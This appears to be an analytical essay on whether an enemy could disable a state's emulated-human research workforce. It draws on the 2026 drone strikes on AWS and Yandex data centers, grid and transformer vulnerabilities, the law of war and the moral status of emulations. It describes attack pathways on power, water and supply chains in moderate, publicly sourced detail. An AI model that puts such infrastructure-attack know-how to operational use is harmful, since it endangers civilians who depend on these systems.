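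A state could use many sites and still let emulations talk with their teammates by copying whole teams. Hanson expects employers to copy teams together, so that the members already know each other and their work. A state could start a copy of a ten-person design team at each of ten sites. The members of each team would talk face to face in virtual reality and send written results to the other teams. At 28 megawatts per emulation, each site would need 280 megawatts, as much as a large data center but well below the biggest. After 20 years of steady improvement, hardware might be efficient enough that each site would need only 2.5 megawatts.

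Independence would have drawbacks for the teams. A reader who commented on *Em City By Combo Auction* suggested that slow communication relative to thought would make communities more self-sufficient in information. They would need their own copies of whatever they work with, might work for a long subjective time between accepting a contract and delivering the result, and would have to guess further ahead about what their customers want. Weapons designers would have similar trouble. Ten copies of the same team start with the same habits and blind spots, and may well spend a subjective month on the same dead end before anyone reads the others' reports. Frequent written exchanges would limit the waste, and at a speedup of 1,000 they take minutes.

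At modest speedups the state needs none of these arrangements, because easy long-distance communication by itself favors spreading out. An emulation running at five times human speed can hold an ordinary meeting over a good line with a colleague 2,000 km away, and neither has to commute. Nearby colleagues are always slightly easier to reach, which gives emulations some reason to cluster, but at that speed a serious risk of attack, or even a large difference in electricity prices, outweighs it.

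### At which speeds concentration is forced

At speedups up to about 10, communication delay requires at most that each individual emulation run in one place. A state that put its whole workforce on one campus would be doing so for convenience. Convenience may be enough to decide where the emulations are housed, but with money and a few years' notice, the state can spread them across several sites.

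At a speedup of 100, colleagues who want to talk freely have to be within about 100 km of each other, so a large country could not spread one closely knit team across its whole territory. The team could still occupy many separate buildings, and written exchanges with any place on Earth would involve at most 20 subjective seconds of travel time.

At a speedup of around 1,000, Hanson's argument is strong for any group that depends on quick conversation. Its members have to live within about 10 km of each other, and almost no arrangement of cables can change that. The state can still put another group on the other side of the country. At a speedup of 10,000, a group that needs to talk has to fit on one campus. According to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), such an emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A supervisor 10,000 km away, running at the same speed, could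 still return comments on a chapter with only 17 subjective minutes of transmission delay.

In the most extreme case on that page, a speedup of a million, an emulation does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. At that speed, colleagues must be within 10 meters of each other to hold a conversation, and a reply from 10,000 km away takes about 28 subjective hours. That is roughly as fast as overnight mail once was for scientists, and research institutes in different cities cooperated with much slower communication.

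Delay can therefore force the members of a team to be close together, but it doesn't force all the teams into the same city at any of these speeds. The second premise holds only if the workforce runs very fast and nearly everyone in it has to talk to nearly everyone else. Neither is likely to be true of the first emulation workforce. If a rival found that workforce on two or three campuses, it would be because the owner had decided that building more was too expensive or too slow.

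## Missile and drone strikes on data centers

The third premise is that an opponent can disable the two or three campuses that house the workforce. The workforce is in danger only if this is true. Evidence for it was scarce until 2026, when Iran and Ukraine both attacked large commercial data centers.

### Destruction and loss of service

An attacker destroys a data center by damaging its buildings and computers so badly that the owner has to replace them. A data center loses service when it can't do its work for a time. Destruction always causes loss of service, but so can far less damage that leaves every chip intact.

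Data centers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large one has to shut down within minutes if its cooling fails. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the cooling units, diesel generators and gas turbines are exposed, and that damage to them can stop a site without a direct hit on the server halls. He quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as saying that losing some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline.

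A loss of service stops the research, and how long the outage lasts depends partly on what was damaged. An owner with spare chillers might restart an intact computer hall in weeks, but one who has lost the chips has to wait for a factory to make more. Emulations are also much more vulnerable than a bank's database to sudden power loss, because the fast memory they run in goes blank, erasing whatever they have learned since the operator last saved their mind states.

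### The attacks of March 1, 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded with strikes on American bases in the region and, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, on airports, hotels, and oil and gas facilities. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The same morning, debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense institute, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure.

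AWS reported that the drone strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power, and that water from the firefighting caused further damage. Local fire departments also shut off both the power supply and the generators while they worked. Backup generators therefore can't keep a data center running if firefighters need to cut all power to the building.

AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones, each with its own power, cooling and network connections. Customers who run their programs in several zones should hardly notice when one zone fails. The attack disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, and in Bahrain one zone had a long power outage. The attack disrupted about 60 AWS services, which in turn disrupted banks, payment systems, delivery apps and business software. The disruption stayed local, whereas earlier software faults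 at AWS caused outages around the world (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*).

AWS badly underestimated how long repairs would take. In notices quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, AWS first expected to restore connections to the affected zone in several hours, and later expected recovery to take at least a day. On April 30, 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted and AWS expected recovery to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

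On September 15, 198 days after the attack, AWS stopped trying to recover some customer data. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones, was permanently lost. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and said it would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* notes that AWS has not published how much data its customers lost.

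### Whether Iran aimed at the sites, and what it did next

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose. Iran had struck other targets in the Gulf fairly precisely, and a Shahed can easily hit something as large as a data center. After the attacks, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The evidence that Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site is weaker, because the first damage there came from a strike next to the site. However, Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the site to find out what part such centers played in the enemy's military and intelligence work.

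That explanation fits RUSI's view that Iran probably didn't know whether American or Israeli forces were using these buildings. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to hurt the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, impose costs on companies that matter to the American stock market, and make ordinary people feel the war. A state attacking a rival's emulations would have a more specific aim and would need better intelligence about what was running in the building.

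Iranian drones hit the Bahrain site again a few weeks later, and another strike followed in early April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. A second Bahrain zone failed that month, which took the whole region offline. In *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai*, Morales describes an internal AWS memo that listed several zones as "hard down" (completely unavailable) and gave no date for their return. *Data Center Warfare* (Vogt and Kollars, 2026) recounts that another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai and that Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets.

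The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed in July. On July 21, Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced that it had struck the Bahrain site with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American strike on a nuclear plant under construction, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. Three days later, a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) carried a second statement, in which the Guard claimed to have destroyed the remaining buildings. Both accounts rest on Iranian statements. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reported no effect on Amazon's services, because the customers had long since moved. In October, Iran's security chief threatened to attack data centers and the undersea cables that serve them if the fighting resumed.

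The long outage is therefore a poor measure of how quickly a company can repair a data center. AWS was working in a war zone, at sites Iran had hit repeatedly, and had little commercial reason to rush new equipment into a building that might be hit again. A government that had lost its best emulated researchers would try harder to restore the site, but its enemy would have just as strong a reason to attack it again.

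### Why separate zones failed together

A common-cause failure occurs when one event or shared dependency disables several supposedly independent sites at once. Suppose each of three zones has a one in a hundred chance of being out of service on a given day. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are out together is one in a million. If there is also a one in a thousand chance that an enemy has disabled all three, the total rises to about one in a thousand, almost all of it due to the enemy. Adding a fourth zone would reduce the chance that all fail independently to one in a hundred million, but if the enemy can reach that zone too, the total stays at about one in a thousand.

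The AWS zones had separate equipment, which protects against a burst pipe or a local power cut. But all the zones of a region are within 100 km of each other, according to Chan, so the zones of each Gulf region were in the same country at war and relied on the same air defenses and emergency services. Most importantly, they faced the same enemy, and an attack on one zone, unlike a fire, makes attacks on the others more likely, because someone who has decided to attack Amazon will look for more of its buildings.

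Slow repairs also caused separate failures to overlap. In Bahrain, the two zones failed about a month apart, in March and April. If AWS had restored the first before the second failed, customers would have had a working zone to move to within the region. AWS later said that the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". In the UAE, where the strikes took out two zones at once, the standard recovery plans failed immediately, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame whom Chan interviewed, had warned that after several buildings are lost, the remaining ones may not have enough capacity for all the work.

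AWS keeps its zones close together so that they can exchange data quickly. Fast emulations would have the same reason to stay close. At a speedup of 100, a team that talks freely would have to fit into an area about the size of an AWS region, so its members would share many dangers. At a speedup of five, they could be far enough apart to have different power grids and air defenses, but they would still face the same enemy.

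### How far the Gulf sites resemble an emulation site

The Gulf attacks showed that drones can put large, ordinary data centers out of service for months. If those data centers had housed an emulation workforce running at five times human speed, each emulation would have lost about 2.7 subjective years of work by September 15, and a state with a six-month lead would have lost its entire lead.

The buildings were easy targets, however. They were within range of a hostile neighbor, and their guards, fences and cameras were meant to stop intruders rather than missiles or drones. A state that planned to house its most valuable researchers in such a building could armor it or surround it with air defenses. Chris McGuire, a former White House technology official whom Kahn quotes, suggests that companies building data centers in the Middle East may need missile defense for them.

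The AWS customers were also better off than emulations would be because they could move to other data centers. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes the company as saying that most of them restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still reach. Their work thus resumed long before the damaged data centers were back in operation. Every cloud region has many of the servers that a bank's software runs on, but a hundred emulations would fill two or three of the largest AI campuses of 2026. Unless the state had kept spare capacity, it would have to seize other people's AI data centers, which the enemy might also be attacking.

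After 20 years of steady progress in hardware, a hundred emulations might be able to move about as easily as a bank.

### A site deep inside a defended country

The Gulf attacks reveal little about how well a data center in Indiana would hold out. Iran was attacking its neighbors across the Gulf, and Indiana would have been much harder to reach. Few states have weapons that can cross an ocean, the target would have more warning, and the attacker would risk retaliation against its own territory.

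Ukraine's attacks on Russia in October 2026 are better evidence. Over a few days, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The first two were at Sasovo and Kaluga. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports that the third was at Vladimir, a city on the far side of Moscow from Ukraine. By then, Russia had been defending itself against drones for years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that people across the country had trouble sending email, paying for things and navigating.

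The three sites were in different regions of Russia, much farther apart than the zones of an AWS region, yet Ukraine hit all of them in only days. They housed all three of Yandex's supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips, an American design that Russia will find hard to replace. Within days Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Spreading a workforce over three sites is evidently not enough to protect it if the enemy knows where they are and can reach them all.

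The Kaluga strike also suggests that a large data center, though easy to hit, is hard to destroy completely. The campus covers 1.4 million square feet and has a capacity of 63 megawatts, about enough for two emulations on 2026 hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* calls the damage severe, but Russian state media admitted only the loss of multiple modules. If each emulation ran inside a single module with its own power and cooling, a hit on one module would stop only the emulations in it.

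Data centers are exposed wherever they stand. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, most are large, above ground and impossible to move, unlike the American B-1 bombers that left Britain in October 2026. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus because of the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

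On this evidence, the third premise is true of an unprotected site that an enemy's drones can reach. Ukraine's drones can now reach targets well beyond Moscow. No state has tested the premise by attacking a data center on another continent.

### What a nuclear strike would add

Baum worried about a few large nuclear bombs hitting a few giant cities. A nuclear explosion destroys ordinary buildings over a radius of kilometers and starts fires over a wide area, and fallout can keep repair crews away for weeks or longer. One explosion could destroy the computers and their power supply and kill the technicians who know how to fix them. An explosion high in the atmosphere can also emit an electromagnetic pulse that damages distant electrical equipment, including the grid.

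How many emulations one bomb could destroy depends on how fast they run. A single large weapon might destroy a whole team running at a speedup of 1,000, because its members have to be close together. At a speedup of five, they could be too far apart for one explosion to reach them all.

Drones have already kept data centers out of service for over six months, so an attacker who only wants to stop the research has less reason to use a nuclear weapon. A nuclear strike would also kill many people nearby and risk nuclear retaliation. It makes more military sense against a site that smaller weapons can't damage, such as one deep underground. Nuclear strikes are also important to Baum's question of whether a civilization of emulations would survive a war, because survival depends on how much the enemy destroys as well as how long the work stops.

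### The law on dual-use targets

The law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives and forbids attacks aimed at civilians or civilian property. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage. Neutralization covers loss of service, so an attacker who only switches a site off must meet the same test. Attacking a military objective is still forbidden if the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely regard these rules as binding on every state.

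The laws of war are hard to apply to data centers because soldiers and civilians share them. Kahn reports that the American military runs some of its work on AWS, including an AI model it uses for some intelligence tasks. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* blames Washington for putting the Gulf's data centers to both military and civilian use. Military use can make a commercial building a lawful target. But RUSI points out that an attacker can hardly tell whether a given building holds military work, since cloud companies don't publish client lists and can move work between sites. Even if Iran had known of military use, RUSI doubts that it would have justified the harm to everyone else who depended on the buildings.

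A laboratory where emulations design weapons for the state is an easier case, since its work contributes to the war and stopping it would bring a clear advantage. An attacker might still struggle to show that the advantage was "concrete and direct", because the benefits of research usually lie years ahead. This objection is weaker if the emulations run much faster than humans, as they might finish in one year a weapon that would take human engineers ten.

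The attacker would also have to know which building to strike. Satellite images show chillers and power lines, but not whether the chips inside are running emulated weapons designers or a film studio's special effects. An owner who ran both in the same building would make it harder to attack lawfully, but would also put the film studio's work at risk of being hit.

### Equipment or a population

The discussion so far has given no weight to harm to the emulations. If they are equipment, the attacker has to consider only the human staff, the neighbors and the civilian services that would fail. A large data center needs few staff, so an attack on a remote campus might seem to kill almost no one, but it could kill a great many people if emulations are persons.

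| Status of the emulations | May an attacker aim at them? | Do their deaths count as civilian harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment of a weapons laboratory | Yes | No |
| Members of the armed forces | Yes | No |
| Civilians who design weapons | Usually not, but the laboratory remains a target | Yes |
| Civilians with unrelated work at the same site | No | Yes |

The third row probably describes most of the workforce that a defense ministry would want. Workers in a munitions factory are civilians, so an attacker may bomb the factory but has to weigh their deaths. Legal experts have left open a possible exception for civilians whose knowledge could decide a war, such as the nuclear weapons scientists of the Second World War. A state would copy a designer a hundred times because her knowledge was that valuable, so the exception, if it exists, might apply to her and every copy.

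One argument for counting emulations as persons is that they remember a childhood, have plans for next week and would object to being destroyed, for the same reasons as the people whose brains they copy. If having a mind depends on how a brain works rather than on what it is made of, a faithful emulation has one. Killing it would then be wrong for the same reasons as killing a human, even if the strike hit only the data center's cooling plant.

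One reply is that a computer model of a brain may have no experiences, just as a computer model of a storm makes nothing wet. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and a working emulation would not settle it, since it would claim to be conscious either way. The protocol requires attackers to treat someone as a civilian when that person's status is in doubt, but it has no rule for doubt about whether something is a person. Giving emulations some weight is the cautious choice, and it matters more as their number grows. On 2026 hardware, a one-gigawatt site would hold fewer people than many office buildings, but after 20 years of progress it might hold as many as a small town.

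A more practical objection is that legal protection would be easy to abuse. A government could start a thousand civilian copies in its weapons laboratory and then accuse anyone who attacked it of planning a thousand murders. Governments have used human shields similarly. The law forbids this, and the presence of civilians doesn't make a military target immune, though an attacker must still take their deaths into account. Copies would make shields far cheaper, since they need only hardware and electricity. One could answer that a thousand copies made a minute ago should count for less than a thousand different people, because so little would be lost with each. But that answer gets weaker the longer the copies live separately, and copies running at high speed would grow apart very quickly.

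### Whether backups make an attack less grave

If emulations save archive copies as often as Hanson expects, and someone restarts a copy that survived elsewhere, the victim loses only a few minutes of memory. People lose more than that under anesthesia and don't regard it as death. On this view, an attack on a site with good backups deprives the emulations of time and equipment but doesn't kill them, and an attacker should prefer it to bombing a laboratory full of living scientists.

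Anyone who holds that the restored copy is a different person from the destroyed emulation will disagree, because on that view the backup benefits only the employer. Even if the copy is the same person, a stored mind state is no use to that person until somebody finds hardware to run it on, and a defeated country may never do so. The backup may also have been in the building that was hit. Amazon's customers learned in September that they had permanently lost whatever they kept only in Bahrain. An attacker cannot reliably check where a rival keeps its copies, so a commander who assumes that backups exist is risking other people's lives.

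Backups also affect the military advantage that is weighed against harm to the emulations. If the owner has both backups and spare hardware, an attack does little lasting harm to the emulations, but it also achieves little, because they soon resume work elsewhere. If the owner has backups but no spare hardware, an attack can stop the research for months, and the attacker can still maintain that nobody has died for good. This makes such a site the easiest to justify attacking. An owner with no backups would have the strongest claim to legal protection, but its emulated employees would die permanently in any attack that came anyway.

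## Attacks on power supply and sabotage from within

A data center gets its electricity, fuel, water and network connections from off site, so an attacker can shut it down without going near the building. The drones and missiles in the Gulf and in Russia had to reach the data centers themselves, but a substation or pumping station may stand many kilometers away behind a chain-link fence. It often belongs to a small utility that does not know what its customer's computers are for.

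### What a site needs from outside

The harm from losing a supply depends on how long the site can run without it (the grace period) and how long the owner needs to restore it. The table gives rough figures for a large site in the United States in 2026. The grace periods are rules of thumb, and sites differ a lot.

| Supply | How long the site runs without it | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | As long as the backup generators run | Days or weeks for a damaged tower; two to three years to buy new high-voltage cable |
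| Large transformers | As long as the backup generators run | Days or weeks with repairs or a spare; one to four years for a new unit |
| Backup generators | Minutes, if the grid is down too | Often more than a year for new ones |
| Diesel deliveries | One or two days on stored fuel | Hours or days, if roads and depots still work |
| Cooling water | Minutes to a day or two, depending on tanks | Days for a broken main; months for a wrecked pumping station |
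| Network links | Indefinitely, but no results get out | Hours or days for a cut cable on land |

When the grid fails, a data center's batteries take over at once. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in its *Incident Review* of a 2024 disturbance that the batteries only have to last until the diesel generators start. An operator who has prepared for it can also use those minutes of battery power to save every mind state before the power runs out, so that the emulations lose time but keep their memories.

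A diesel generator gets about 3.8 kilowatt-hours from a liter of fuel, so a one-gigawatt site would burn 6.3 million liters a day. That is nearly 190 tanker loads, or one every eight minutes. An owner who ran short could pause most of the emulations and keep the most important ones running. Enough fuel to run 36 emulations for two days would run four of them for about 18 days.

Some AI sites have no such reserve. Microsoft said in late 2025 that its new Atlanta site has no generators or batteries for its AI chips because the local grid is so reliable. This saving makes sense for a company that trains AI models, because an interrupted training run can resume from its last saved point. A ministry that took over such a site for its emulations would first have to add generators.

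Water gets less attention than power. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a medium-sized data center uses about 110 million gallons a year for cooling, and larger ones use up to 5 million gallons a day, roughly the household use of a town of 50,000 people. Storing a day's supply for one of the largest centers would take seven or eight Olympic swimming pools. Sites that circulate the same water in a closed loop need much less.

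The utilities that supply this water are often small and poorly defended against hackers. According to the American Security Project, Volt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the computers of a municipal utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The utility runs the town's power lines and water treatment. American officials believe the group was preparing to disrupt such services in a war over Taiwan.

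A severed network link does the least harm, because the emulations can go on working. A site cut off for a week at a speedup of five would do five weeks of research, though nobody outside could read it. The cut would do more harm if members of a team were at different sites and needed to talk.

### How long a new transformer takes

Electricity travels long distances at high voltage, and transformers in substations lower the voltage for customers. *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*, a 2015 Congressional Research Service report, states that high-voltage units make up less than 3 percent of American transformers but carry 60 to 70 percent of the electricity. One 345-kilovolt model weighs 435 tons. Manufacturers design most high-voltage units for a particular place in the grid, and workers wind the copper by hand.

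Estimates of the wait for a new one differ:

- A mid-2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which POWER's *Transformers in 2026* reports, found an average of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power plants to the grid.
- The IEA's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025) gives up to four years for large units, as do PwC analysts in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).
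- Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* puts the wait at over 12 months for most units and over 24 for the largest.

Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker interviewed by POWER, denies that there is a shortage and says he can deliver a standard substation unit in 12 to 14 months. He has an interest in saying so. He also counts from the day the customer approves the engineering drawings, and the Congressional Research Service put the design work at three to four months, which explains part of the gap between his figure and longer estimates.

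Even Tarver's figure is longer than a six-month lead. A 128-week delay would eliminate a state's two-year lead, and each emulation running at five times human speed would miss 12 subjective years of work.

War could lengthen the wait for replacement transformers. In a Johns Hopkins study, Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao expect the United States to be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high, and about 25 percent short if trade with unstable partners also breaks down (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Only one American mill makes the special steel that large transformers need. A conflict that destroyed a site's transformers could also cut off the materials for new ones.

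However, all of this is weak evidence about the 2040s or later, when the first human emulation might run. In 2010, American manufacturers delivered large power transformers in 5 to 12 months and foreign manufacturers in 6 to 16. The long waits of 2026 come from a boom in demand, much of it from data centers, and manufacturers are building new factories in response. Unless the shortage lasts for decades, the 2010 figures may be the better guide.

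### Shootings at substations

Attacks on substations have caused much shorter outages than the delivery times suggest. In April 2013, gunmen fired on a substation at Metcalf, California, for nearly 19 minutes. They knocked out 17 large transformers and did more than $15 million in damage, according to ASIS International's *Utility Attacks* (2014). Yet no customers lost power, which CBS News attributes to quick intervention. The utility repaired the substation in about four weeks.

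On December 3, 2022, somebody shot at two substations about ten miles apart in Moore County, North Carolina, and cut off power to up to 45,000 customers. Duke Energy had repaired or replaced all the damaged equipment by December 7, according to the House Subcommittee on Energy, Climate, and Grid Security's *Enhancing America's Grid Security and Resilience* (2023). Three weeks after the shooting, attackers damaged four substations near Tacoma, Washington, apparently to cover a burglary, and about 30,000 customers lost power. The Congressional Research Service's *Electric Grid Physical Security* notes that the substations in both attacks had little physical protection.

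Four days would hardly matter to a state with a lead of months. But these were small attacks in peacetime, and the utilities could bring in crews and equipment from elsewhere. They may also have needed smaller transformers than a gigawatt campus does, and smaller ones are easier to find.

Experts disagree about what a coordinated attack on many substations would do. In 2014 the press reported that a study by federal regulators had found that losing as few as nine critical substations during peak demand could black out the country from coast to coast. According to the Congressional Research Service, Energy Department officials rejected the study for its "highly unlikely assumptions". Most analysts accept that a severe regional blackout is technically possible, which would be enough for an attacker who wants to stop two or three campuses.

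Attacks on the grid can also kill people who have nothing to do with the target. Karin Zoanelli, a Moore County resident with chronic lung disease, died after the blackout stopped the machine that supplied her oxygen. The medical examiner ruled her death a homicide, according to WSOC TV's *Moore County family seeks justice four years after fatal substation attack* (2026). A blackout meant for an emulation site would also cut power to its neighbors, and an attacker who respected the law of war would have to take the harm to them into account.

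### Ukraine's grid under attack

Ukraine provides the best evidence of what a state can do to a power grid when it attacks openly. Russia began large missile and drone attacks on Ukraine's power system in October 2022, at first mainly on substations. On November 23, one wave of strikes blacked out most of the country and disconnected its nuclear plants. Engineers reconnected the grid within days.

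In spring 2024 Russia shifted its attacks to power plants, which are much harder to replace than transformers. Ukraine lost about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half its peak demand the previous winter. The attacks continued, and in January 2026, during severe cold, many people in Kyiv had power for only part of the day and President Volodymyr Zelensky declared an emergency in the energy sector.

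Russia has attacked Ukraine's grid for more than three years without shutting it down permanently. Ukraine has rationed electricity, and allies have sent it transformers and generators. A government could give an emulation site the same priority as a hospital and take a transformer from a less important substation instead of waiting for a new one. The public would notice, since a one-gigawatt campus uses as much electricity as about 800,000 American homes. During a hard winter, a government might find it politically impossible to keep emulated weapons researchers running while cities had no power.

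### The day data centers left the grid

On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a transmission line in Virginia. Automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back into service, and each attempt briefly lowered the voltage nearby. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, never for longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared from the grid, and NERC found that all of it came from data centers.

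The data centers' own equipment had switched them to backup power, as its designers intended, and no utility had disconnected them. About 1,260 megawatts of demand stayed off the grid for hours because many sites use a control that counts voltage dips and, after several in a short time, keeps the site on backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand.

The event was closer to a successful test of the data centers' backups, which carried the load for hours, than to the proof of fragility people sometimes take it for. The difficulty was for the grid operators. When so much demand disappears at once, voltage and frequency rise, and operators have to act quickly to prevent damage. In 2024 neither rose to a dangerous level.

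A larger event followed on July 22, 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and a dozen other states, reported that data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid without warning after another line failed. That is enough power for about 135 emulations. When the first group of data centers disconnected, the voltage rose, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM rebalanced generation and demand within nine minutes.

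Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies reused the same reference designs from campus to campus, so thousands of protective devices now react to a disturbance in the same way at the same moment. In 2024 and 2026 they all switched to backup power successfully. If the designs had shared a flaw in the backup system, the same disturbance would have stopped every site that used them, a common-cause failure across buildings with different owners.

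Regulators want data centers to stay connected to the grid through brief disturbances, and NERC expects to include such requirements in its standards in 2027. Savalia admits that a disturbance would then reach further into the building than designers now allow. The owner of an emulation site would have reason to resist the change, since even a moment's loss of power could erase its emulated workers' unsaved memories.

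### Power plants on the site

A campus with its own power plant doesn't depend on distant substations and can keep running through a regional blackout. However, most such plants burn natural gas, which arrives by pipeline and is hard to store in large amounts. An attacker could therefore target the pipeline, and hackers may already have taken the first steps. The American Security Project counts thirteen gas pipeline operators among the roughly 200 American organizations that Volt Typhoon broke into.

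The plant itself is also a conspicuous target. Russia's 2024 campaign shows that a determined enemy will attack power plants, and turbines take years to replace. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A generator may also need its own transformers.

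Nuclear reactors avoid the fuel problem because they run for a year and a half or more between refuelings. But they shut down automatically when something goes wrong nearby, so an enemy might interrupt their output without damaging them. Solar panels with batteries would be very hard to destroy completely, but supplying a gigawatt around the clock would require about 90 square kilometers of panels.

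On-site generation puts much of the power supply near the computers, where the owner can guard it. This removes the danger from attacks elsewhere on the grid, which may be more likely, but it also gives an attacker who can reach the campus another target.

### Electromagnetic pulse

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere can affect electrical equipment over an area as large as a continent. The fast part of the pulse threatens electronics. A slower part acts like a severe solar storm and drives currents through long power lines, which can overheat transformers. When the United States exploded a nuclear weapon above the Pacific in 1962, some streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away.

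A commission set up by Congress warned in 2004 and 2008 that a single weapon could black out a large part of the United States, and that recovery could take months or years. The Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund, estimated in 2019 that such an attack could black out several states, but not the whole country, and would damage only a limited number of large transformers. Supporters of the commission replied that the institute had assumed too weak an electromagnetic pulse.

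Much of the evidence is secret or dates from the 1960s, when electronics were far less delicate, so an outsider can't settle the dispute. Under the milder estimate, an emulation site would have to rely on its generators and fuel. If the commission is right, the spare transformers, the pumping stations and perhaps the chips would fail at the same time, and spacing sites far apart would offer little protection. Only a state with nuclear weapons and suitable missiles could carry out such an attack.

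### Damage with a hidden author

Sabotage is deliberate damage that the attacker tries to pass off as an accident, a defect or somebody else's work. Iran announced its strikes on Amazon's data centers, so they were not sabotage in this sense. Concealment lets a rival do harm without starting a war. It can work even when the damage is obvious. For example, investigators have arrested nobody in the four years since the Moore County shootings.

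The most quoted claim about sabotage of AI data centers comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by two founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government. They toured a roughly $2 billion data center with former special forces soldiers, one of whom said that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. They asked the site's head of security how long he would then need to get it running again, and he answered, "A year? Six months at least."

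Harris and Harris redacted the method, the component and part of the security chief's answer, so outsiders can't check the claim. It rests on one soldier's estimate of the cost and one manager's estimate of the delay. It is also unclear whether the attack would be covert. In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo describes a second story from Harris and Harris, about a real attempt to disable another data center. The attack would have kept it offline for months, but the component and the company are again secret.

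The delay is plausible, given how long suppliers take to deliver large electrical equipment. The low cost is harder to judge. Harris and Harris say that simple, cheap additions would block the least expensive versions of the attack, and that special government powers could shorten the wait for parts. If so, the claim justifies having experienced attackers inspect a site before emulations move in, but it is weak evidence that sites will always be this easy to shut down.

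Harris and Harris's argument about suppliers is easier to assess because it doesn't rely on secret information. Many parts in American data centers, including transformer components, come from China. If the Chinese government wanted to slow an American project, it could delay deliveries and blame high demand. They expect this to happen quietly if China comes to see the project as a threat. The project's operators might never know that the delays were deliberate, since high demand can also cause them.

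People with legitimate access are also a danger. Insiders cause five times as many breaches as outsiders, according to industry surveys cited by the American Security Project. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. A ministry would presumably screen its own staff, but it would also have to trust electricians, cooling contractors and the people who deliver spare parts.

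### Minds that work a little worse

An intruder who reached the computers of an emulation site could alter the minds of the emulated researchers, which is impossible in an ordinary laboratory. A slightly altered emulation might go on working with poorer judgment or a worse memory without anyone noticing.

AI companies already face a version of this problem. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) warns that hackers who steal an AI model can create weaknesses in it and bias its answers. Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, is an industrial precedent. It damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while the control room showed normal readings, and for some time the engineers apparently blamed bad parts.

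The emulation would be bad at judging its own condition. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues found in 2003 that people who slept six hours a night for two weeks did as badly on some tests as people who had stayed awake for a night or more, yet they felt only slightly sleepy. Patients with certain brain injuries sincerely deny that they have any disability. An emulated engineer who had become ten percent slower might attribute the slowdown to the difficulty of the problem.

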